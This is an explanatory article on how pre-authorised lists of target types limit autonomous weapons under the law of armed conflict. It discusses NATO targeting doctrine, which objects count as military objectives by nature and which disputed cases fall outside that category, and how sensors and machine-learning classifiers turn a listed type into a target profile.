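# Pre-authorised target lists for automatic target recognition: restricting weapons to military objectives by nature and keeping the lists current

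## What a target list is and how it limits an automated weapon

Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to known types, such as a tank or a radar. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace it back to the 1970s. In many systems the software only marks an object on a screen, and a person decides whether to fire. In others a match triggers the strike without anyone looking at the object first. A pre-authorised target list limits this second kind of weapon to a short list of object types that a commander approves before launch. The entries are typically military by nature, such as tanks, air-defence radars and warships, so nobody has to work out what the enemy is using them for.

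The idea rests on three rules of the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to check what they are about to hit, limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one. A list of target types helps mostly with distinction. It can keep a weapon from attacking lorries and buildings, but it does not protect passengers on a bus next to a listed tank.

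### From sensor reading to strike

A sensor measures heat, light, sound, weight, a radar echo, or the radio waves that an enemy radar sends out. The software detects objects that stand out from the background and classifies each as the known type it most resembles. It then compares the result with a target profile, the stored description that sensor data must match before the weapon strikes. If the match is given as a score, the object counts as a target only when the score is above a confidence threshold that people set beforehand. An armed system may then fire, while the MQ-4C Triton, an unarmed American surveillance drone, can relay pictures of the object types its operators have programmed it to look for.

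A target profile describes the designer's intended target in physical terms, and the match is never perfect. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, made this the central point of a 2019 discussion paper, with landmines as the simplest case. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when more than about 10 kilograms press on it. Its designers had enemy soldiers in mind, but the profile is only a weight, so a farmer, a cow or a car can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile because fewer things press that hard, but a school bus would still set it off.

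Other weapons use richer measurements. Some anti-armour munitions respond to the shape of a heat source, some torpedoes to the sound of a ship, and some anti-missile systems to a radar signature. A profile made from recordings of individual enemy warships will match very little else, but the weapon may fail to recognise the right ship if its sound does not match the recording closely enough. A looser profile misses fewer intended targets but also matches more unintended objects. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general, which a commander sends against armoured vehicles where civilians also drive. If five armoured vehicles and fifteen cars are on the road, and the weapon carries one warhead and hits the first vehicle it meets, the chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is one in four. A commander who does not know that cars fit the profile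 cannot make that calculation, which is why Article 36 wants users to understand everything a profile will match, intended or not.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have not agreed on a definition for use in international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the main candidates are similar. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) sets out three: the US military's, that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and one in a June 2026 draft from the United Nations expert talks on such weapons. All three describe a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued in 2026) counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous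 weapons. A missile that only locks on to a target its operator has already chosen is not one.

The meaning of "select" is less settled. Sari observes that a person chooses the category, say enemy vehicles with certain features, and the machine then finds an instance of it. Selection is therefore partly human even in a weapon that everybody would call autonomous. Under the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it is meant to engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If "every tank in this valley" is a specific group, a weapon with an approved list of types might count as semi-autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it is unclear whether the US classifications are fine enough for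 different kinds of target group. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

### Named targets, classes and no-strike entries

The term "target list" covers different kinds of document. A named-target list contains individual targets, such as a particular bridge or command post, that people have identified, located and approved one at a time. A class list contains types of object rather than particular objects or places. A no-strike list contains protected places and objects, such as hospitals and schools, that forces must not attack.

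Article 36 distinguishes named targets from classes of target. A gunner or bomber crew applies force to a "where and when". People judge that the target is at a particular place at a particular time, so the shell or bomb needs no model of what the target looks like. With a class list, the weapon applies force to a "what" that people have described, and its own sensor readings determine the place and time.

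### One radar's way through NATO's lists

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar stands on a hill outside a town. In deliberate targeting, which is slow and planned, the radar would pass through the six phases set out in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine.

The process starts before anyone has looked for this particular radar. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves target sets, which are broad groups such as air defences or ballistic missiles. In phase 1 the commander of the joint force turns political guidance into objectives and picks the target sets that serve them. In phase 2 intelligence analysts study the enemy's air defences as a whole to see which parts the others depend on. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, reports that this analysis can take many months. When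 the analysts find that the radar on the hill matters, they record its identity, location, function, significance and description in an electronic folder. The radar then goes on the Candidate Target List, which holds objects still being developed as targets.

Intelligence staff then carry out quality control, checking whether the information in the folder is accurate. Ekelhof, working from an earlier edition of the doctrine, calls this step vetting and stresses that it is more than a formality, because facts can change during the long analysis. The next step is validation, which operations staff lead. A board under the commander or a delegate makes the decision, with intelligence officers and a legal adviser taking part. According to Ekelhof, they ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether an attack is consistent with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement,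 whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what the likely consequences are of collateral damage and of leaving the target alone.

If the answers are satisfactory, the radar moves to the Joint Target List. If a clinic is nearby, the commander may also put the radar on the Restricted Target List and record the exact restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it. If the analysts had found that the radar belonged to a civilian weather service, it could have gone on the No-Strike List.

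A target on the Joint Target List still needs approval before it can be attacked. In phase 3, planners look for a suitable weapon and estimate the damage it would do around the hill, including to the town below. In phase 4, the commander approves the Joint Prioritized Target List, which NATO treats as a formal order to the air, land and sea components to engage the targets on it. The list covers a set period, such as one round of air tasking. In phase 5, the crew carries out the mission. Just before the strike, they must obtain positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, from sight or sensors, that the object in view is the valid target. NATO divides positive identification into two parts, function and location. In phase 6, staff assess the result and recommend either attacking again or removing the radar from the prioritised list.

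Dynamic targeting handles targets that are identified too late for the planned cycle or that nobody expected. The staff still develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target, but they do so in hours or less and with less information.

### Approving a type that nobody has seen in place

Suppose a weapon with a class list encounters the same radar. The commander has approved attacks on two types of air-defence radar within a 20-by-20-kilometre box for the next two hours. The staff may not know there is a radar on the hill. It has no folder or entry on a candidate list, and no lawyer has asked about the clinic.

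Some of the checks in NATO's cycle remain, but they apply to different things. There is no intelligence about an individual radar to test, so quality control has to establish whether the profile's pattern of signals belongs to the listed type and what else shares it. Validation becomes a judgement about the type. The machine's match replaces positive identification but meets only half of NATO's requirement, since the software can confirm the object's function but can check its position only against the edges of the box, not against an approved location. The estimate of collateral damage is weakened most, because planners can say something about the box as a whole but cannot model a blast at a particular spot they have not considered.

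NATO's nearest equivalent to a class list is the target set, the outermost of what Sari describes as a series of filters. A target set can be broad because people will narrow it later. Ekelhof notes that it can even include civilian installations, which forces may attack only if each one qualifies as a military objective. People don't narrow a class list later, so everything on it must be a lawful target wherever in the box and whenever in the two hours the weapon finds it. The practical reason for confining the list to objects that are military by nature is that their legal status is likely to stay the same between launch and strike.

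According to the ICRC, users of such weapons do not choose the particular object to be struck and probably will not know which it will be, so they must judge in advance whether every strike that could occur anywhere in the area while the weapon is active would be lawful. It is disputed whether a judgement made at launch can satisfy the legal duty to verify each target.

Still, a class list works better than a named-target list against targets that move. A truck-mounted air-defence radar can be moved an hour after an analyst has fixed its position. The named entry is then useless until someone finds the radar again, but a weapon that searches for that type of radar can still find it nearby. Article 36, which is critical of these weapons, acknowledges that armed forces value them because they can do this, react faster, and sometimes strike more precisely or with less explosive than the alternatives.

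### Objects on no list

If the people who draw up a class list forget combine harvesters, the omission is harmless, because the weapon attacks only listed types. The same omission would make harvesters targets for a weapon that may attack any large vehicle except those in a stored catalogue of protected types.

A target list names what the weapon may attack, so an omission disadvantages the attacker, who might, perhaps, miss a chance to hit an enemy missile launcher that nobody thought to include. If the list instead named what the weapon must not attack, an omission would harm civilians, such as the owner of a harvester left off the list. Nobody could complete a list of exceptions, because there are many more kinds of civilian object than kinds of air-defence radar.

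The class list is also more consistent with the law, under which an object normally used for civilian purposes counts as civilian if there is doubt. Article 36 objects to profiles of "what is not to be targeted" on this ground, because if a weapon holds fire only for things it can recognise as protected, it is up to civilians to be recognisable. A weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance, which is the usual proposal, would have to recognise many sorts of vehicle, with markings that are harder to see in some conditions than others. If people learned that a red cross stops certain weapons, the emblem itself would be at risk of misuse. Article 36 also fears that commanders who trust the software to avoid civilians may use force in places they know too little about. It is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line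 of fire, because the setting is controlled and an aircraft can appear in only a few ways. Even so, it suggests that operators should ignore any such feature when they estimate civilian harm.

NATO requires an object to be validated as a target before anyone may attack it, even if the object is not on the No-Strike List. The target list and the No-Strike List therefore back each other up, and the same combination makes sense for an autonomous weapon. A tank in a hospital yard, for example, is a permitted type of target in a forbidden place. Planners could exclude the hospital's coordinates from the search area, but only if somebody has recorded the hospital.

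A class list protects an unlisted object only if the software can tell it from the listed ones. If the software cannot tell a harvester from a tank, it will produce a false match, however good the list is. The list also fails to protect civilian vehicles if an entry is too broad, such as "military truck" in a place where civilians drive the same model.

### Area, time and supervision

For these reasons the list is always combined with other limits, most obviously on where and for how long the weapon may search. If, for example, a weapon wrongly matched one civilian vehicle in a thousand, it would produce two false matches on average after examining 2,000 of them. Halving the search area, with the same density of traffic, would reduce that to one. A smaller area and a shorter search also mean that the commander knows more about what is there and that this knowledge has less time to become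 outdated. A tank column that is alone on a road at four in the morning may be surrounded by refugees at noon. The ICRC has argued that legal assessments should be reasonably close in time to the strike, and that the assumptions behind them must still hold when it happens.

Limiting the number of strikes also limits how many mistaken attacks a weapon can make, and a smaller warhead reduces the harm from each one. Self-destruct or self-deactivation devices end the weapon's search if nobody is there to stop it.

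Another approach is to keep civilians out of the area. International rules allow certain landmines only inside a marked and fenced perimeter that military personnel monitor. Article 36 points out that often the fences decay, the guards flee, and the duty to stay away gradually shifts to the civilians.

Supervision means that a person watches the weapon operate and can cancel or suspend an attack. Its effect depends on how many seconds the person has to intervene. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that forces used the autonomous mode of defensive systems only where an engagement would be too short for a human to respond. In such engagements, a supervisor can probably stop the next shot more often than the current one.

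All of this depends on the profile staying as the commander approved it. If software revises the profile during the mission, the weapon is using a version the commander has not approved. Article 36 therefore proposes banning profiles that change during use, but accepts that forces may load different approved profiles between uses.

### Present practice

The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. In automatic operation it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without input from an operator. In effect its class list has one entry, incoming airborne threats. The American Patriot and the Israeli Iron Dome, which defend areas on land against missiles, can perform the same sequence.

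According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, and in most cases only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. Forces have used them far more freely, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict mines and to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one type of offensive weapon that could find and attack targets by itself, the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects a matching target. Israel's Harpy, built to attack radars, is an example. People set the category of target in advance, which amounts to a class list, along with two companion controls, the area and the loitering time.

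This record supports only limited conclusions. Ekelhof excludes self-defence systems from the analysis of targeting because a crew facing an incoming missile has little time to plan and follows no elaborate process. The range of targets is narrow in large part because little apart from weapons flies at a warship at several hundred metres a second. Sari expects better sensors and machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places, and the ICRC already sees forces loosening the constraints on where, and against what, they use such weapons. Over land, where there are also civilian vehicles such as lorries and tractors, a commander who wants the same narrow range of targets has to write it down and enforce it.

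## Which objects are military objectives by nature

Every object on a pre-authorised target list must meet the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying it, capturing it or denying the enemy its use must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either test is a civilian object.

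Several military powers, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol. The definition still binds them if it is customary law, meaning a rule states follow because they accept it as legally required. Gill, Geiß and colleagues (2017), in *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law*, the report of an International Law Association study group, hold that the definition is customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a reference page on the law of cyber operations, quotes a 2016 speech in which the US State Department's legal adviser described the definition, in the same wording, as customary law.

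The American reading of the first part is broader. *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus In Bello* (Dinstein, 2002) describes a US Navy handbook that replaces "military action" with "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The handbook's example is the raw cotton that Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War because the Confederacy sold it to buy arms. Dinstein thinks the link is too remote, since almost any civilian activity could count as sustaining a long war.

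### Four ways to qualify

A missile launching site is a military objective by nature. A mountain pass or a merchant ship anchored in a military port can be one by location. Purpose means intended future use, as in Dinstein's example of a passenger liner that a state openly plans to turn into a troop ship when it mobilises. The enemy may attack the liner at the outbreak of war, before any soldier has boarded, provided that it has stopped carrying passengers. Use means present function. In September 1914 the French army requisitioned Paris taxis to carry reserves to the Marne, and they were military objectives while they did so.

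To apply the last two criteria, an attacker has to know what the enemy is doing or plans to do, and attackers get this wrong. In 1944 the Allies bombed the abbey of Monte Cassino, assuming that no army could have resisted using such a good observation point, but the Germans had stayed out of it. Dinstein concludes that attackers must determine purpose from enemy intentions they know about, rather than from worst-case guesses.

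Classifying an object as a military objective by nature requires much less knowledge of how it is being used. Gill and colleagues point out that a military aircraft in a hangar remains a military objective even though nobody is flying it.

The treaty does not list the objects that qualify. Jurists meeting at The Hague drafted a list for air warfare in 1923, but it never became a treaty, and the ICRC attached another to its own draft rules in 1956. Sassòli and Cameron (2006), in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*, think that the 1977 negotiators were right to adopt a general definition, because it can be applied to different situations and new technology. They warn against assuming that certain objects may always be attacked or that others never may. Dinstein regrets the choice because he thinks an abstract definition gives the people who must verify a target no workable test. He would have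 added a list of examples. Sassòli and Cameron's warning applies to a target list that names classes of object, because including tanks, for example, decides in advance that the weapon may attack every tank it finds.

### Where "nature" ends

Writers define an object's nature in much the same way. Dinstein calls it the object's "intrinsic character". *Chapter 4* of the Government of Canada's military handbook, which deals with objects, describes things that are "fundamentally military in character" and gives weapons, equipment, vehicles and bases as examples.

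Lists based on these definitions differ far more than the definitions themselves. Dinstein's has sixteen headings, starting with fortifications, weapon systems and warships but also including arms factories, weapons laboratories, power plants that serve the military, main railway lines and major motorways such as the German Autobahnen. The ICRC's October 2025 paper gives a much shorter set of examples: warships, combat aircraft, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, weapons in general and the radars that armed forces use. A rule that restricts a weapon to military objectives by nature is therefore much stricter under the ICRC's reading than under Dinstein's.

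Lawyers disagree most about bridges. Dinstein classes those on main roads and railways as military by nature and thinks most others qualify by purpose, use or, above all, location. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Dinstein cites, classes bridges as military objectives by location. Françoise Hampson and Frits Kalshoven, both quoted by Dinstein, deny that a bridge is a military objective as such. Kalshoven compares it to a school, whose status depends entirely on the actual situation. Dinstein rejects the comparison because a school becomes a target only in extraordinary circumstances, whereas a bridge nearly always has some military use.

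Gill and colleagues discuss a compromise that experts convened by Harvard University proposed in a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare. The experts listed objects that are always military by nature, including military aircraft, weapons, warships, fortifications, depots, defence ministries and arms factories. A majority held that other objects, such as airfields, railways, bridges, power plants and oil depots, become military by nature only in certain circumstances. The ICRC objected that an inherent attribute must be permanent, and that these other objects can therefore qualify only by use, purpose or location.

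"By nature" is a useful limit on autonomous weapons only if the ICRC's view prevails in this debate. If a bridge can be military by nature one day and civilian the next, the phrase no longer identifies objects whose status will stay the same between launch and strike.

There is less disagreement about airfields than the two lists suggest. Almost everyone considers an air force base military by nature, while under the Canadian handbook a commercial airfield qualifies only if the enemy uses it for military aircraft or intends to. Dinstein holds that barracks remain military objectives even when deserted, while Gill and colleagues say that deserted barracks housing refugees do not, unless their purpose or location makes them so. These views can both be right, because barracks keep their military function when the soldiers leave but may lose it if refugees move in.

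Defence ministries appear in Dinstein's catalogue, in the Harvard experts' permanent list, and among the ministries in the ICRC's 1956 draft. But they are poorly suited to a class list, because a ministry looks like any other office block.

Nearly all the disputed objects are buildings or infrastructure. Because these are fixed in place, staff can find and study each one and put it on a named-target list without settling whether, for example, bridges as a class are military objectives by nature. The undisputed objects are mostly mobile fighting equipment, which is also what a class list is most useful against.

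### Cases of doubt

Article 52(3) of the Protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that the enemy is not using a house, a school, a place of worship or another object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" to contribute to military action. At the negotiations some states wanted an exception for the zone where opposing forces are in contact, but they lost the vote. Dinstein notes that the presumption applies only when there is actual doubt, so soldiers under fire from a sniper in a minaret may treat the minaret as a target. How much doubt is needed to trigger the presumption is "by no means clear".

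The United States long rejected the presumption that persons and objects are civilian. From 2015, its law of war manual stated that under customary law "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Pentagon changed the text in July 2023, and the current version requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. The same revision added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

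A list of objects that are military by nature avoids most of these questions. People do not normally dedicate tanks to civilian purposes, so nobody has to ask what a particular tank is being used for. The remaining doubt is about identity, such as whether the object in the field is a tank or a combine harvester. Read literally, the treaty's presumption does not cover that doubt, because it deals with objects that the attacker already knows to be of a civilian kind. Doubts about identity would instead fall under the separate duty to verify targets. The ICRC states the presumption more broadly in its online casebook, applying it to any object whose classification is in doubt.

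Neither reading fits an autonomous weapon well. Dinstein places the doubt in the attacker's mind, but there may be no attacker watching when the weapon strikes. The only people who can have doubts are those who approve the target type, the area and the confidence threshold, and they have to consider before launch what else might match that target type.

### The Red Cross argument from stable status

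The ICRC wants a treaty that limits the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

The argument for restricting these weapons to military objectives by nature begins with the duty to judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that starts at activation, because humans must make the legal judgements and no human intervenes afterwards. It cites the 1996 protocol on landmines as a precedent, since several of the protocol's rules on attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it began only when the weapon selected an object, a supervisor with a live picture might be able to make some of the legal judgements at that point. The case for judging every strike in advance is therefore stronger for a weapon that is out of contact than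 for one that somebody is watching and can stop.

The ICRC says that users can make this advance assessment only if the targets' legal classification will "likely remain stable" until the strike. Whatever triggers the weapon must meet both parts of Article 52(2) at that moment, and the user must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

Stability depends on time as well as on the kind of object. The status of a bridge with an armoured column halfway across it is quite stable for the next two minutes, while a tank's status is less certain over six months because the war may end or the tank may be scrapped. Nature is therefore a good guide for a search lasting hours, but a worse one for a device that waits for months. The premise also applies more to classes of objects than to individual ones. An officer may know a great deal about one bridge, but nobody can know in advance that every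 bridge in a 20-by-20-kilometre box will be in military use when the weapon arrives.

The third premise is that objects military by nature are safer targets because their contribution to the enemy's war effort is "less variable and less context-dependent" and because they are easier to tell from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship by mistake. But one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

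An object can have a stable legal status without being easy to recognise, and vice versa. A defence ministry's status is stable, but the building looks unremarkable. A bridge is easy to recognise from the air, but its status changes with the traffic. Military lorries are as military by nature as tanks, but they are hard to tell from civilian ones where civilians drive the same model. The ICRC says that using a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. A sound list should therefore include only objects that are both military by nature and unlike anything civilian in the area.

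The last premise is that objects that are not military by nature change status with context. A civilian vehicle that the enemy requisitions to take soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. A hotel housing troops stops being a military objective when they leave. Purpose is even harder for a machine to assess, because the signs of an enemy's intentions are subtle and impossible to list in full. The ICRC concludes from this that "sweeping or anticipatory" classification is impermissible, "except to some extent" for objects that are military by nature.

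A class list depends entirely on that exception, because it classifies objects in advance. The ICRC quotes the general rule from Gill and colleagues' report, but the corresponding passage there contains no exception. Gill and colleagues derive the rule from the second part of the definition, which requires a definite advantage in the circumstances of the time and applies to tanks as much as to hotels. The ICRC's words "to some extent" leave open how far the exception goes, and it concludes only that confining weapons to this category carries "a lower risk" of striking something that turns out to be civilian.

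### Hard cases

A tank on a plinth outside a museum matches the shape in the target profile. It contributes nothing to military action, and by the reasoning Gill and colleagues apply to barracks full of refugees, its nature has changed. Sassòli and Cameron hesitate to call a tank a civilian object merely because destroying it would bring no advantage, but they have no doubt that attacking it would be unlawful. A Canadian officer following the flow chart in the Government of Canada's handbook would classify the museum tank as civilian. The presumption in Article 52(3) helps little because tanks are not normally used for civilian purposes.

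The status of a wreck in a scrapyard is less clear because it depends on the yard. A wreck in an army recovery yard may be repaired or used for parts, and Dinstein counts military repair facilities as objectives by nature, whereas the same wreck at a metal merchant's is scrap. A sensor that measures the shape of the hull cannot tell the two yards apart, though an intelligence officer with a map might.

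A museum tank is a problem for the ICRC's argument even though its status is stable (it has been civilian since the museum acquired it). The argument also depends on everything of the listed type in the search area having the same status. That is a fair assumption on an open front but a poor one in a city with a military museum. Staff can exclude the museum from the search area, as they can a hospital, if they know about it.

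Armoured ambulances cause the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. Armies often build them on the hull of a standard personnel carrier, as the US Army did with the M113. The Harvard experts excluded medical transport from their list of military vehicles, and the Geneva Conventions protect the mobile units of military medical services. According to the Government of Canada, a military medical establishment loses its protection only if the enemy uses it for hostile acts outside its humanitarian function and ignores a warning. A weapon working from a class list cannot give such a warning or determine whether the enemy has heeded it. A list can therefore include "armoured personnel carrier" only where the profile distinguishes the ambulance version from the others or where people have good reason to think there are no armoured ambulances in the area.

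In some cases, whether an object may be attacked depends on the people inside it. Suppose a tank has lost a track and its crew is climbing out to surrender. The tank is still military equipment that the enemy could repair, but the crew is now protected. Dinstein insists that soldiers who are only retreating remain lawful targets, and that they become immune only through surrender, wounds, sickness or shipwreck. The ICRC observes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Even a white flag means surrender to some states, including Belgium and France, and a wish to negotiate to others, including Canada and the United States.

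The ICRC raises surrender as an objection to weapons that target people, which it wants banned. Tank crews fall between its categories of people and objects. A weapon that targets a tank also kills the crew, whose status can change within seconds, for example if they surrender, while the tank's status stays the same. Shortening the time between a person viewing the scene and the strike reduces the risk that the crew's status will change unnoticed. Restricting the weapon to certain types of object does not remove that risk, except perhaps for types that carry no crew, such as incoming missiles.

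A military truck is still a military truck when it carries food for civilians, just as a military aircraft is still a military aircraft when it is in a hangar. It is harder to judge whether the truck is worth destroying. If it will later carry shells, destroying it weakens the enemy, but the rule of proportionality requires weighing that advantage against the expected harm to the aid workers on board and the people waiting for the food. A commander who knew about the load might well have to hold fire.

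If the truck is carrying prisoners, they may be the attacker's own captured soldiers. The treaty's proportionality rule refers only to civilian lives and property, so its text does not settle how to count captured soldiers. The class entry "military truck" includes none of these facts, and trucks carry more varied loads than tanks do.

A radar that only guides airliners is civilian. If its operators also pass the data to air-defence batteries, it can become a military objective by use, even if civil aviation still depends on it. The Canadian handbook takes this position on "dual-use" objects generally. Such a radar does not belong on a class list, because its status depends on where its data go. An air-defence radar built to guide missiles is military by nature and remains so if controllers also use it for civil flights, but the danger to those flights then counts in the proportionality assessment.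 "Radar" is therefore too broad an entry for the list, but the designation of a particular air-defence radar will usually be narrow enough.

An enemy warship is a clear example of a military objective by nature, but belligerents may not attack one moored in a neutral port, because the separate law of neutrality forbids fighting in neutral ports and waters. The Canadian handbook's statement that military objectives may be attacked "anywhere and at any time" therefore cannot be taken literally here. The Protocol also restricts attacks by location, though only for states that have joined it. Article 56 forbids attacks on military objectives at or near a dam, dyke or nuclear power station if the attack could release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. An air-defence radar beside a reactor can thus be a military objective by nature and still be unlawful to attack. Planners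 can deal with both cases by excluding such places from the search area.

Lastly, an object's military nature does not establish which side it belongs to. A neutral state's frigate is as military as the enemy's and may come from the same shipyard. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks. The first part of the definition concerns the enemy's military action, so anyone who lists only a type of object is assuming that everything of that type in the area belongs to the enemy.

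### Whether nature alone supplies a definite advantage

An object that is military by nature normally meets the first part of Article 52(2). Lawyers disagree about whether it also meets the second part without further inquiry.

Dinstein thinks that an object with an inherently military attribute "automatically constitutes a legitimate target for attack in wartime". In support, he quotes a 1999 textbook by Marco Sassòli and Antoine Bouvier, who could not imagine an object that contributed to one side's military action but whose destruction would not help the other side. In 2006, however, Sassòli and Cameron stressed that a military objective must meet both conditions, contributing to one side's military action and offering the other side an advantage if destroyed. They gave the example of a tank that nobody may attack because destroying it would bring no advantage.

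Some members of the International Law Association's study group thought that if an object is military by nature and contributes to military action, attacking it might almost automatically offer a military advantage. Others disagreed, and the whole group rejected the idea for every other kind of object. Gill and colleagues concede that examples of a contribution without an advantage are rare, and they offer one from computer networks. An ordinary router contributes to military action when armed forces send data through it, but destroying it gives an attacker no advantage if the network immediately sends the data another way.

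The sceptics' reading fits the text better. If a military nature were enough, the words about circumstances ruling at the time would be redundant for the objects that armies attack most often. The second requirement can also exclude an object that a list of types would include, such as the museum tank. During active fighting, though, the two readings differ little in practice. Under the Canadian handbook, the attacker must honestly and reasonably expect, on the basis of more than speculation, that the attack will contribute meaningfully to the success of the whole operation, and the safety of the attacker's own forces counts as an advantage. Almost any working enemy tank near the front meets that standard.

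A commander can establish the advantage for an operation instead of for each object. The ICRC provides a model in its discussion of proportionality. Suppose a force sends loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The commander may judge the advantage of each strike in the light of the whole attack, without knowing which radar it will hit, because silencing any radar of the listed type helps to disable the system. The same reasoning could apply to the advantage required by Article 52(2), although the ICRC does not apply it there.

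This works only while the operation lasts. Several states have declared that they assess military advantage over an attack as a whole, but both Dinstein and Sassòli and Cameron emphasise that an attack in this sense is a finite event, not the entire war. Once the raid is over and the aircraft are home, the commander needs a new reason to hit another radar, and it has to be a military one. Sassòli and Cameron think that even an attack on an object of a military nature would be unlawful if its main aim were to break civilian morale. Dinstein likewise excludes attacks meant to change the enemy's position in negotiations. An approval that lists only "air-defence radars" therefore does not address the second part of the test. One that lists "air-defence radars of these two types, in this corridor, during tonight's raid" ties the attack to an advantage that somebody can check.

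### Entries that pass and entries that fail

Incoming missiles and shells most easily qualify as military objectives by nature. They have no crew and no civilian use, and stopping them has an obvious military advantage. Enemy submarines and surface warships on the open sea qualify almost as easily, provided that the profile excludes hospital ships and the vessels of neutral navies. The same is true of mobile missile launchers and of purpose-built air-defence radars listed by type. It is also true of tanks and self-propelled guns on an active front where only the enemy operates the type.

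Tanks need extra conditions in a town, near a museum or scrapyard, or where both armies use the same models. Armoured personnel carriers need assurance that ambulances will not be mistaken for them. Air-defence radars that also serve civil flights need a separate judgement of the danger to airliners. Military trucks qualify in law but are doubtful entries almost everywhere, because of what they may be carrying and because civilians drive similar vehicles. They might be acceptable on a desert road that civilians have abandoned. Air bases, barracks and depots are also military by nature, but they do not move, so staff can assess each one individually and listing them as a class adds little.

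"Bridge", "airfield", "power station", "radar" and "vehicle" are unsuitable as classes on a target list because each covers many objects that are civilian at any given time. Motorways and main railway lines are unsuitable for the same reason, although Dinstein calls them military by nature. Defence ministries are unsuitable because a weapon could not recognise one. Vehicles that the enemy has borrowed from civilians are also unsuitable, even if they are carrying soldiers, because they may soon return to civilian use.

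## How a listed type becomes something a machine can recognise

When a commander puts "tank" on a class list, engineers have to translate the word into quantities that the weapon can measure, because no sensor directly measures whether an object is a tank. In the systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed in 2017, these quantities were usually shape and height for tanks, and speed, radio emissions or both for missiles. The software ignored anything that did not match. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this a very crude way of applying the principle of distinction.

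These quantities stand in for the legal criteria, which are an object's contribution to the fighting and the advantage of destroying it. A tank's shape is only evidence that it meets them. In the Article 36 podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) point out that designers have to translate a human idea of the target into a pattern of data. Suppose the designers describe a tank as a hull about seven metres long with a hot engine at the back. A combine harvester might fit that description, while a real tank with a cold engine, half hidden behind a barn, might not.

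Designers used to choose which features the software measured. Template matching, which *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023) dates to the 1980s, searches an image for a patch that resembles a stored picture, such as the outline of a fighter jet. Newer systems use neural networks, software that learns from many labelled examples which features distinguish one type from another. It is often hard to tell which features a trained network uses. Kayser and Pletsch mention an algorithm for telling huskies from wolves that identified wolves by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them.

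### A radar's signal and a tank's outline

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how much a profile can differ from the legal category it represents. One is the Harpy, a loitering munition that compares the signature of each radar emission it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. If it finds a match, it dives on the transmitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

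The other weapon is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a camera. In 2019 its manufacturer, Rafael, announced that the bomb could use deep learning, which uses neural networks, to learn the characteristics of a target type before the strike and then recognise the target as it approached. Two years earlier, Boulanin and Verbruggen had found machine learning for target recognition only in experiments. In normal use the pilot selects a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael said that the user's policy would determine whether a bomb could attack something else if it failed to find its target, and that automatic selection of a second target might be added later. Sari therefore treats the SPICE-250 as a model for a more autonomous weapon that searches an area for several types of vehicle whose positions nobody knows at launch.

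In Sari's analysis, the Harpy confirms its target by detecting the hostile emission that defines the category. The weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correlate.

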